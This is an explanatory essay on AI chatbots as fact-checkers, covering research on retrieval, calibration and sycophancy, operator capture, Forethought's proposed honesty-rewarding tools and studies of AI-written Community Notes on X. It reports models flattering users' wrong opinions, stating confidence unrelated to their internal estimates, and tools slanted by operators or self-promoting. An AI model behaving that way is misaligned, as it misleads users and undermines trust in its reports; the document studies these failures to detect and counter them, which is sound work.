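# Truth-telling AI as an aid to judging claims in politics, on social media and in organisations

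## What a truth-telling AI is and how it can fail

A truth-telling AI is an AI system that people use to check whether claims are true, and that is meant to report what the evidence supports, regardless of whom it pleases. People mostly use general chatbots for this, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each is built on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that learns from very large amounts of text. Suppose someone posts on a social network that crime in their city has doubled since the new mayor took office, and that the council is hiding the figures. A reader who is unsure whether to believe the post asks a chatbot, "Is this true?"

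### From question to verdict

Other people have shaped the answer before the user types anything. The model absorbed most of its information about crime and mayors from training text that people wrote. The developer then chose which kinds of answer to reward during post-training, a further round of training that shapes how the model answers. The company that runs the chatbot (the operator) usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the question and that the user usually does not see. Mistakes or somebody's interests can affect the answer at any of these stages.

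According to *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the standard research design divides checking into three stages: extracting the claim, retrieving evidence, and producing a verdict with a justification. Extraction can be difficult. The post about the mayor contains at least two claims, the doubling and the hiding, plus a hint that the mayor is to blame, and the model also has to identify the city, the offences and the years. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) reports that the model sometimes missed claims that a text only implied, and sometimes split one complex claim into too many simple ones. Full Fact, a British charity, built a tool to match new statements with claims it had already checked. According to its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the tool often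 confused different people or places until its developers added a component that recognises names. A similar mistake with the mayor's post would produce a well-sourced answer about the wrong city.

Retrieval is the step in which the model searches for documents and bases its answer on them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this step affects accuracy. A small open model checked 293 claims from standard test sets, first using small collections that held only evidence chosen by human annotators, then using the full collections (some twenty million Wikipedia passages, or the archived web pages for each real-world claim). With a single search per claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss. A larger model would probably lose less. But no search engine can find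 evidence that hasn't been published, such as figures a council is hiding. Full Fact's human checkers often contact the person who made a claim and ask for an explanation, whereas a chatbot normally works from what has already been published.

The model must also judge the sources it finds. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, put 100 claims from fact-checkers' files to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat and rated the sites that each one cited. Sites of low credibility made up about 2% of ChatGPT's rated citations and about 1% of the others'. But because ChatGPT cited 14 to 20 pages per conversation, 14 to 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. An answer can then match its sources and still be false, because the sources are false. When GPT-5's "thinking" mode gave it more time to reason,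 the low-credibility share fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. Outside groups can interfere at this step without any access to the company, by filling the web with pages for chatbots to find. The operator can interfere more easily, by limiting the sites that the search may return.

At the verdict stage, a model can err even when it has the right evidence. One of Pavlíček and colleagues' test claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The system found the sentence that refutes this, and the model wrote that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A safeguard changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed "supported". In the easy condition, the system gave this label to 34 claims for which the annotators had reached a definite answer, and the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. Repeated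 runs also showed that identical requests can produce different verdicts.

The reader sees only the explanation, and the platform controls its position, its prominence and whether it includes links. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests that users of X addressed to Grok, the platform's own chatbot, in January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, so a reader who wanted to retrace the steps usually had no starting point. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest only asserted a verdict.

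### Truthful, honest, calibrated

A chatbot that finds only last year's police figures, and reports them faithfully, has said something false without misrepresenting anything. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, supply the vocabulary for this. A system is truthful if, whenever it states something, that thing is true. It is honest if, whenever it states something, it believes that thing. It is "undeluded" if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone guarantees very little about the world. (A system that never says anything satisfies both definitions of good speech perfectly, so a developer has to aim for usefulness as well.)

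Evans and colleagues argue that public standards should target truthfulness. Outsiders can check a statement against the world, but nobody can dependably tell what an arbitrary AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. Enforcing honesty alone would also leave a loophole. If training rewards a convenient falsehood and penalises dishonesty, a system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". They compare this to a company lying through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be untrue. Since no system can be right about everything, they propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such.

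Truthfulness requires somebody to judge what is likely to be false. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take over the judging body and use it for censorship or propaganda. Honesty needs no such body, but it is very hard to verify, harder than truthfulness. An AI can also mislead people without saying anything false. "Recorded crime fell last month" may be true but thoroughly misleading as a reply to the post about the mayor. Evans and colleagues reserve the term "broadly truthful" for systems that also avoid misleading people with true statements and are open about the limits of their knowledge.

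That last requirement is mostly a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer proves right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Asked to predict a person's age at death to within one year, they put their chance of being right at 34.2%, when the real chance was 9.6%. Fresh and contested political claims are presumably hard questions, so models are likely to give the weakest warning of error where the reader most needs one. Choosing the most accurate model doesn't guarantee the best calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant,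 Yang and Huang, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

Some of this overconfidence may be closer to dishonesty than to ignorance. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it studied have a well-calibrated internal estimate of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is nearly unrelated to it. Post-training on human feedback raises their stated confidence further. If the internal estimate counts as a belief, which is debatable, these models are saying something other than what they believe.

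Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can also make a model's answer differ from the one it could have given. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion attached. All 14 were swayed by the user's opinion to some extent. Average accuracy fell most, from about 57% to 28%, when the user presented a wrong answer as a shared view ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"). Whether the user claimed to be an expert made little difference, and larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions. *SWAYed by False Premises* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) found much less sycophancy when users asked than when they asserted, so "Is this true?" is a better prompt than "I'm sure this is true".

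Users have difficulty detecting sycophancy themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Error and capture

Suppose the chatbot replies that the post is false and that recorded crime rose by 12%, when newer police figures show that it doubled, as the post claimed. The search may have missed the newer figures, which would be an error. Or the operator may support the mayor and have removed the one newspaper that printed the figures from the list of permitted sources. That would be capture, which is the bending of an AI system's answers towards the interests of an owner, a government, a customer or an outside group, usually without the user knowing. The reader would get the same words and links in both cases.

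A politically slanted fact-checker is easy to build. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) made a left-leaning and a right-leaning one from the same model, using a system prompt and a list of allowed news sites. They compare the user to someone who hires an agent without knowing the agent's training, competence or biases, and who can judge only by the work delivered. That is a poor test of a fact-check, because a person who could already judge the verdict wouldn't have needed to ask.

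Capture can be detected, if at all, by comparing many answers. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) lists signs that an independent evaluator could look for. The system might contradict itself when it talks to different audiences, or it might become more evasive, change its tone or switch sources when a question touches politics or the developer's commercial interests, compared with a similar question that doesn't. Such a pattern would show a slant, but not necessarily that anyone intended it, since lopsided training text can also produce one. To tell whether the slant was deliberate, an investigator would need to see the system prompt, the source filters and the records of post-training.

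Outside interference makes it harder to assign blame. Evans and colleagues would hold developers and the people who instruct the system responsible for negligent falsehoods, but they thought that a falsehood caused by misleading outside information was probably not negligent. That was reasonable in 2021, but developers now know that propagandists plant pages for chatbots to find, so trusting such a page looks much more like negligence.

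### Why people ask anyway, and how often the answer is right

Without AI, people often get no answer about whether a claim is true. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) followed 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours through the 2022 US midterm elections. Professional fact-checkers addressed 47% of them. The median check came out four days after the rumour appeared, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds.

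The profession is also shrinking. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped. Money is the main worry, named as a top challenge by 89.1% of the organisations in Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025. In September 2026 it began testing crowd-written Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing professional checks there too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checks. Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) reported that notes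 on Instagram reached just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

Chatbots also depend on fact-checkers. Vykopal and colleagues collected ChatGPT conversations, and about 89% of them cited at least one fact-checking site. The claims being checked came from fact-checkers' files, which inflates the figure, but a chatbot that replaced fact-checkers would still lose some of its best sources.

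How far a reader should trust a verdict depends on the checker's accuracy and also, less obviously, on which posts it checks. Take a checker that is right 90% of the time, on true and on false posts alike, and run it over 1,000 posts of which 100 are false. It correctly flags 90 of the false ones. It also flags 90 of the 900 true ones. Half of its "false" verdicts are therefore wrong, although the checker is exactly as good as advertised. The picture changes as the share of false posts rises:

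| False posts per 1,000 | "False" verdicts | Of these, wrong | "True" verdicts | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1%) |
| 300 | 340 | 70 (21%) | 660 | 30 (5%) |
| 500 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

A system that scans every post in a feed, most of them true, may be near the top of the table. A chatbot that checks posts only when asked is probably lower, because people ask about posts they doubt. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a plain true or false verdict on a post, it called 51.4% true and 48.6% false. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, but when about half the posts are false, mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel. A checker with the 90% accuracy assumed here would call 48.6% of posts false if about 48.3% really were.

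Users therefore filter the posts by asking about ones they already doubt, which makes the checker's "false" verdicts far more believable. But the share of "true" verdicts that are wrong rises from about one in 82 to one in ten, and a reader who has just been reassured has little reason to look further. The checker's accuracy may also fall below 90% on these posts, because posts that puzzle people enough to ask about are likely to be harder than average. Michael and colleagues found that models are both less accurate and overconfident on hard questions.

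## Forethought's proposal for AI tools that reward honesty

A fact-check mostly helps the person who reads it. Forethought, a research nonprofit that works on how society can prepare for advanced AI, hopes that if checking became cheap and common enough, politicians, companies and pundits would also mislead people less, because they would expect somebody to notice. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that could bring this about. In February 2026 they became the first group in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series of 19 imagined tools that also includes some for forecasting, negotiation and advising decision-makers. Forethought calls these early sketches and expects that the versions worth building may look quite different.

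The idea goes back at least to *Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024), which described a chance to steer AI towards helping people form accurate beliefs and away from persuading them of false ones. In a longer essay for Forethought later that year, Finnveden argued that people already understand the world less well than their technology allows, because political and self-serving incentives distort what they believe. Better AI won't remove those incentives by itself, so the five tools are meant to change them.

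### The five tools

"Community notes for everything" would extend a feature of X to the rest of the web. On X, contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note once enough people across the political spectrum have rated it helpful. In Forethought's version, an AI system reads the page a user has open and writes a note where one seems needed, backed by a longer report with sources. A classifier predicts whether a large consensus of the page's likely readers would find the note helpful, so the note can appear before anyone has rated it. Real ratings then correct the predictions. The note appears on a small card beside the claim. In Forethought's mock-up, the card on an article about data centres and a water crisis explains that agriculture, not data centres, contaminated the water. Forethought estimates that checking a tweet-length post would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents,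 which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers. But because the classifier predicts approval rather than truth, a correct note would not appear if one party's supporters would reject it.

This is the only one of the five that large numbers of ordinary readers already see, and only on X. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes building the bot that wrote the first AI note to win public approval there. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes that X displayed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. OpenErrata, a prototype browser extension, underlines incorrect claims in red on Wikipedia, X, LessWrong and Substack; its Chrome store page showed 19 users in April 2026. Young's *Introducing "Is this true?"* presents another prototype extension, which sends a sentence the user highlights to the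 AI search engine Perplexity and returns a label with some context.

Rhetoric highlighting is for text that misleads without stating anything plainly false. Forethought imagines software that would split a text into its stated and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages from any work it cites, and look for techniques such as selective quotation, insinuation and loaded wording. It would faintly underline the problems serious and clear enough to justify interrupting the reader, who could hover over the underlining for a one-line explanation. Writers could run the same check on their own drafts. The difficulty is cost. In an hour, someone might read 30 pages of 20 sentences each. If each sentence needs five calls to a model, and each call uses 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), checking that hour's reading would take three million tokens and cost at least $1, possibly hundreds of dollars,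 at late-2025 prices. Forethought therefore suggests starting with high-stakes or widely read text, or with a simple button that checks whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for. Early versions of the assessment software exist, but nobody has yet made it a smooth part of everyday reading.

Reliability tracking assesses a person or an organisation. Software compiles the speaker's past public statements, takes a sample, and sorts it into factual claims, predictions and promises. A model then scores whether the factual claims agreed with primary sources, whether the predictions came true, and whether the speaker kept the promises on time. A browser widget shows a separate rating for each type, with a warning for speakers who score badly. It might also show that someone is reliable on one topic but habitually overpromises on another. According to Forethought, early prototypes exist,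 and assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

Scoring statements is harder than collecting them. Many public statements are vague, and Forethought would average the score for these over their plausible readings. It would mark claims on disputed subjects as controversial or let users choose which sources to trust. Speakers could also earn a good record by saying only dull things or by deleting claims that later look wrong, so the tracker would have to record who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It would also face lawsuits from some of the people it rates poorly.

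Epistemic virtue evaluations apply the same scrutiny to AI systems. Forethought wants an open set of tests for calibration, clarity, sycophancy and bias, with regular rankings that journalists can use. In the main test, the "flip test", the tester gives a model two scenarios that differ only in which company, party or client stands to benefit, and checks whether the model consistently favours one side. A flip test involving the model's own developer tests directly for capture. Another test would reward a "pedantic mode". A grader would list every claim that a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer and mark the model down for any that could be read as false. Developers train towards whatever a test measures, so Forethought would change the tests from time to time. Work on flip tests has begun. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists $50,000 for David Rozado,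 whose work includes checking whether models judge a study's methods consistently when its results favour different political sides.

Provenance tracing would let a reader follow any claim back to its origin. Software would break documents into single claims, follow the citations behind each one, guess at links the author left out, and use the quality of the sources along the chain to calculate how far to trust the claim. It would also spot circular citation, where several articles cite one another as support. The reader would get a tree of sources to explore, or a one-screen summary of why the claim looks solid or contested. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors accumulate when models work on the output of other models. If a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a chain of ten links entirely right only about 60% of the time.

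Parts of this are under development. The Future of Life Foundation ran a competition, announced in *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, for AI methods that build traceable, reusable bodies of evidence. By October 2026 it had awarded more than $200,000. One test case was the origin of COVID-19, on which six attempts to calculate the odds from the same evidence had given answers spanning 23 orders of magnitude. A good provenance tree could show where those analysts disagreed, but the reader would still have to decide which of them was right.

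### Why detection could make honesty pay

Forethought makes its central argument in words, but invented numbers make it easier to test. Suppose a politician can gain 10 (say, ten thousand votes) by falsely claiming that a rival plans to cut pensions. If voters find out in time, the gain disappears and the politician loses 30. Write *p* for the chance that they find out. On average the false claim brings in

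(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 30 = 10 − 40*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 25%. Above that, honesty is the better policy even for someone with no scruples. In general, lying stops paying once *p* exceeds *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain and *L* the loss.

If a correction arrives after people have voted, the politician keeps the gain of 10 even if the lie is caught, and the chance of detection must reach 33% to deter lying. This is a reason to prefer notes that appear while people are reading to fact-checks that take days, as professional ones did in the 2022 US midterms.

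The size of the loss depends on how everyone else behaves. Forethought explains this with the idea of an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that sustains itself. In a high-honesty equilibrium most public statements are honest, so a lie stands out, people think it worth investigating, and the liar loses a lot. In a low-honesty equilibrium lying is unremarkable and liars lose little, so people go on lying. In the table, the gain stays at 10 and the other two numbers change.

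| Society and tools | Chance of detection | Loss on detection | Average result of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies cause outrage, little checking | 10% | 30 | +6 |
| Lies cause outrage, fair tracker | 50% | 30 | −10 |
| Lies are unremarkable, fair tracker | 50% | 2 | +4 |
| Lies are unremarkable, excellent tracker | 90% | 2 | −0.8 |

A tracker that catches half of all lies is enough to discourage lying in the first society, but it changes nothing in the second, where detection would have to exceed 83% before lying stopped being worthwhile. That is awkward for the proposal, because the second society needs the tools most. Better detection might still help there if it deters even a few speakers, because the remaining lies would become more noticeable and the penalty for them would grow, which would deter more speakers. Forethought thinks a society is most likely to tip from one equilibrium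 to the other during periods of technological change. That seems plausible, but the argument about incentives doesn't establish it.

Speakers can also adapt by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A tracker that scores only factual accuracy would reward them for it. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* acknowledges in a footnote that politicians would turn to subtler language if voters used these tools, but argues that the net effect would still be strongly positive, because provenance is hard to fake and removing the crudest rhetoric is already a gain. Much then depends on whether rhetoric highlighting works, and it is among the less developed of the five tools.

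### Indifferent audiences, rival trackers, wrong flags

The calculation so far assumes that everyone who could punish the politician sees the tracker's verdict and acts on it. If only some of them do, the chance of detection multiplied by the share who act has to exceed 25%. If a tracker catches 90% of lies but influences only one voter in five, the product is 18%, and the lie still gains the politician 2.8 on average.

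One reader of Forethought's newsletter suspected that motivation is most of the problem. The reader wrote that people who feel threatened often talk about politics to maintain alliances, and that accuracy doesn't matter for that purpose. A commenter on a later essay, *AI for AI for epistemics*, pressed its authors to say plainly how much risk would remain even if their suggestions were carried out. One author replied that people might not care about reasoning well even if someone worked out how to do it.

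People also have to come across the tool. The forum discussion of *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) was mostly about this. The commenter mako yass pointed out that hardly any browser extension is ever widely adopted, and that developers had built web-wide annotation many times before (Hypothes.is, for example). Ad blockers are the main exception, used by about 30% of internet users, but they appeal to everyone and have had decades of publicity. Henry Stanley, who was building a version of "community notes for everything" as a Chrome extension, suggested starting with a small set of pages that one community reads, such as the top 20 posts on Hacker News. Another commenter, dschwarz, proposed putting the tools inside AI assistants. Mako yass replied that anything on the open web has to survive constant hostile input, and that a system run mainly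 by an AI model isn't robust enough for that.

Forethought accepts that most people won't seek these tools out. It suggests building them into platforms people already use, or giving them to experts who pass on the benefit, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. *A full epistemic stack*, by staff of FLF writing in a personal capacity, adds that most people needn't check anything as long as everyone knows that they, or their AI assistants, could. This argument is convincing for a scientist or a company whose reputation depends on a small, attentive audience, but less so for a politician whose supporters will never hear what the experts found, or won't believe it.

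Suppose next that each party's supporters trust a different tracker. The opposition's tracker catches 90% of the politician's lies, but opposition voters were never going to vote for the politician anyway. The supporters' tracker catches only 10%, and the payoff is back at +6. To deter lying, a tracker has to expose lies to people whose good opinion the speaker could lose. A reader of Forethought's newsletter wrote that much would depend on whether people trusted the underlying models not to be subtly biased. The reply conceded that a lack of trust might hold some of the tools back, and suggested epistemic virtue evaluations as a partial remedy. The reader still expected a split even with a perfectly fair tool, since half the public would see it as left-wing and the other half as right-wing, and wanted a separate language model with all of its training data open to inspection. Letting users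 choose their trusted sources, as Forethought suggests, would make reliability tracking easier to accept, but it could also produce this split.

Writing for Forethought in 2024, Finnveden suggested that groups with different political affiliations could each verify a shared AI system, or could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converge. A conservative who distrusts a university's checker might believe one that conservatives built, and if the two usually agree, both become more credible. But the systems might not agree, and each group would have to want an accurate system more than one that flatters its views.

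One way the tracker's mistakes weaken the incentive to be honest is by punishing honest people. If it wrongly flags 10% of true statements, an honest politician loses 3 on average, and the tracker has to catch 32.5% of lies, up from 25%, before lying becomes the worse choice. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an AI bot that writes notes on X got a video of the "No Kings" protests wrong and later corrected itself. Such corrections may not reach everyone who saw the mistake.

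The second effect is that when lies are rare, most flags fall on true statements, so sensible people take flags less seriously. Suppose they reduce the penalty in proportion, so that if only a quarter of flags are right, the speaker loses a quarter of 30. Take a tracker that is right 70% of the time, on true and false claims alike, and 2,000 claims of which 250 are false. It flags 175 of the false claims and 525 of the true ones, so a quarter of its flags are right and a flagged speaker loses 7.5. A liar now averages 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 7.5 = −2.25. An honest speaker averages −0.3 × 7.5, which is also −2.25. If lying became any rarer, people would discount flags further and liars would do better than honest speakers, so in this model dishonesty settles at 12.5% of claims. With a tracker that is right 90% of the time, it settles at about 0.5%. The argument for honesty therefore still holds with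 an imperfect tracker, but the amount of lying that remains depends heavily on the tracker's accuracy.

### Deserved and undeserved trust

Forethought's main concern has shifted from building the tools to trusting them. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, it expects AI to do a growing share of research and software development, so that anyone with enough computing power can build a strong tool quickly. The hard part would then be getting people to trust the right tools, and keeping the tools accurate on questions where nobody can easily check the answers. At present, a good misinformation tracker takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, whereas computing power is available to anyone who can pay for it.

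Forethought considers "trust lock-in" the central danger for misinformation trackers. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early tool can keep its position without deserving it. Someone with an agenda might build a tracker that looks neutral, but Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product will arrive first and then, for commercial reasons, recommend itself and disparage its rivals. A tracker is unusually well placed to do this because people who consult it about which sources to trust may also ask it about its competitors.

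The other main danger is what Forethought calls epistemic misalignment, where a tool steers people away from the truth and nobody can tell. A developer can score a forecasting tool against what happened, but has no such score for whether an explanation clarified something or merely satisfied the reader. A tool trained on readers' approval may simply become more persuasive. The experiments in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased suggest that users wouldn't notice.

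Forethought also expects some opponents to use AI to sabotage good tools directly, or to produce polished material that casts doubt on them. Early failures could lead to more failures, because models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and because people with poor information find it hard to recognise better sources. Societies have recovered from bad information before, partly because spreading it took a lot of human effort and people had time to adapt, but AI reduces both the effort needed and the time available.

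As a defence, Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, with records detailed enough to settle disputes about whether a tool deserves trust. Organisations with the best motives often lack the money to build leading systems, so it suggests they concentrate on publishing evaluations of other people's. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought describes one such evaluation, which tests whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. If they consistently do worse, the system may be misleading them, even if every sentence it produced was true. Finnveden also wanted a law against paying others to make their AI systems favour the payer.

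Records and evaluations help only if people accept the evaluator, so they don't remove the problem of trust. They do make it smaller, because a few dozen journalists and researchers from different camps can examine an evaluation that millions of users never will. Finnveden argued for starting early, because people may support a strong method for finding the truth while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, and oppose it once they learn that it won't.

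Forethought wants early adoption too, although it acknowledges the risk of lock-in. Some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and it would be worse if the people most worried about misplaced trust held back and let others take it. Small, careful prototypes seem unlikely to get that advantage, since OpenErrata has only 19 users and general chatbots already have a large audience.

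## AI-written Community Notes on X

Community Notes, the model for Forethought's "community notes for everything", began in January 2021 as a small pilot in which volunteers wrote and rated notes. Notes started to appear under posts in November 2022. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, and they now write more than half of the notes readers see. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear.

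### How a note wins approval

A majority vote would let the larger political camp choose the notes. X uses a bridging algorithm instead, a scoring rule that favours notes with support from people who usually disagree. It counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and it models each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

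The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The two factors represent viewpoint. The software has no data on who is left-wing or right-wing, but it gives similar factors to people who tend to like the same notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, left-leaning raters get negative factors and right-leaning raters get positive ones. A note that appeals to the left also gets a negative factor, so the product of the two factors raises the predicted rating from left-leaning raters and lowers it from right-leaning ones. The note term is the approval that neither generosity nor politics explains. The software looks for the numbers that best fit all the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. X then displays the note if its note term is high enough, and originally set the threshold at 0.40.

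Suppose 100 people rate two notes on the post about crime and the new mayor. Eighty have a factor of −1 (left) and twenty have +1 (right). The overall mean is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and the penalty is small enough to ignore.

| | Average from 80 on the left | Average from 20 on the right | Plain average | Note factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
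| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A the formula gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.0 on the left and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 on the right, which matches the ratings. Note A has the higher plain average, but X displays note B because note A's note term is too low. The calculation does not depend on whether either note is true.

X has added other conditions over the years. A note now effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's engineers. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US free-market think tank R Street, describes another rule that holds back notes whose early support is sharply polarised, even when most raters liked them. Notes without a verdict stay in a queue labelled "needs more ratings".

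### How bots became writers

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Almost anyone with a verified email address and phone number can connect a bot, but it has to pass a test on 50 trial notes before raters see its notes. Nearly all of its links must work, almost none of its notes may be abusive, and enough of them must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the claim without adding opinion. After that, a bot's daily quota depends on its net success rate (notes displayed minus notes rejected, as a share of the total). A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. By the end of June 2026, 65 accounts had started this process, 32 had published a note for rating, and 19 were still active.

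Bots can write notes only on posts in the feeds that X gives them. A post enters a feed when users request a note on it or show doubt in some other way, such as by asking Grok in a reply whether it is true. Someone who has had Grok's answer may no longer want a note, however. The smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day in June 2026 and contained the posts with the strongest demand for notes. The largest averaged 24,389, and only bots with a good record could use it.

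In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post and Grok drafts the note. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the software selects which suggestions to use in a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions produced by 5 May 2026. Later versions scored better than first drafts on average, although many notes got worse before improving. The software adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement. About one suggestion in twenty objected to any use of AI.

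X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by humans alone. The median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, against 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Revision makes it harder to get enough ratings, because each version needs new ones and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. But 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so the feature may be reaching posts that are harder to correct or that fewer people care about.

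### One bot against human writers

Li and Bakker ran their own bot from November 2025 to January 2026 and published its prompts. For each post, Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to cover left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. It also read the replies to check whether people were treating the post as a joke. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. For the rest, it used Grok's evidence to write a note of under 280 characters, and the software checked the links, length and tone before submitting it. The bot did not read other people's notes on the same post.

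It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and 42,521 people supplied 108,169 ratings of the two sets. All three political groups rated the AI notes helpful more often:

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The advantage shrinks towards the extremes. Li and Bakker fitted a model to the individual ratings, and if *f* is a rater's factor, their coefficients give

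AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

on the scale from 0 to 1. A rater at the exact centre scores AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage is down to 0.06 at *f* = 0.3 and disappears at about 0.55 on the right, but on the left it lasts until about −1.0. Beyond those points the equation predicts that raters prefer human notes. The ends of a fitted curve are its least reliable part, so the exact crossing points don't mean much. Still, this bot was clearly better at winning over moderates and the left than the committed right.

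The AI notes' advantage was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%.

### Why two studies seem to disagree

Although the bot's notes were rated better, X displayed only 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts. R Street found the opposite in its study of 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

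Much of the difference comes from which human notes each study counted. R Street included human notes on any post. Bots work from feeds of posts that users have already flagged, which tend to be widely seen, so their notes get ratings more easily. On the posts that Li and Bakker's bot wrote about, human writers did twice as well as R Street's human average. About 18% of R Street's human notes also said that the post was not misleading, a kind of note that bots can't submit. Some of the "human" notes also came from software. Indicator found that the most active contributor was linked to Web3 Antivirus, a security start-up that uses an automated process to publish notes on cryptocurrency scams. R Street identified AI writers by their official registration, so it would have counted automated notes from an ordinary account as human.

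Timing explains most of the remaining difference. A person can write a note as soon as they see a post, but the bot had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts where both wrote notes, 66.0% of the human notes came before the bot's. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

A note with fewer ratings scores lower, even if they are just as favourable, because of the penalty for large values. Suppose the penalty acts like three extra ratings pulling the note term towards zero, and a note would settle at 0.45 with unlimited ratings. With 51 ratings, it gets 0.45 × 51/54 = 0.425, and X displays it. With 22 ratings, it gets 0.45 × 22/25 = 0.396 and stays hidden.

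Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer:

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, notes on all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same posts, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Same posts, notes written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

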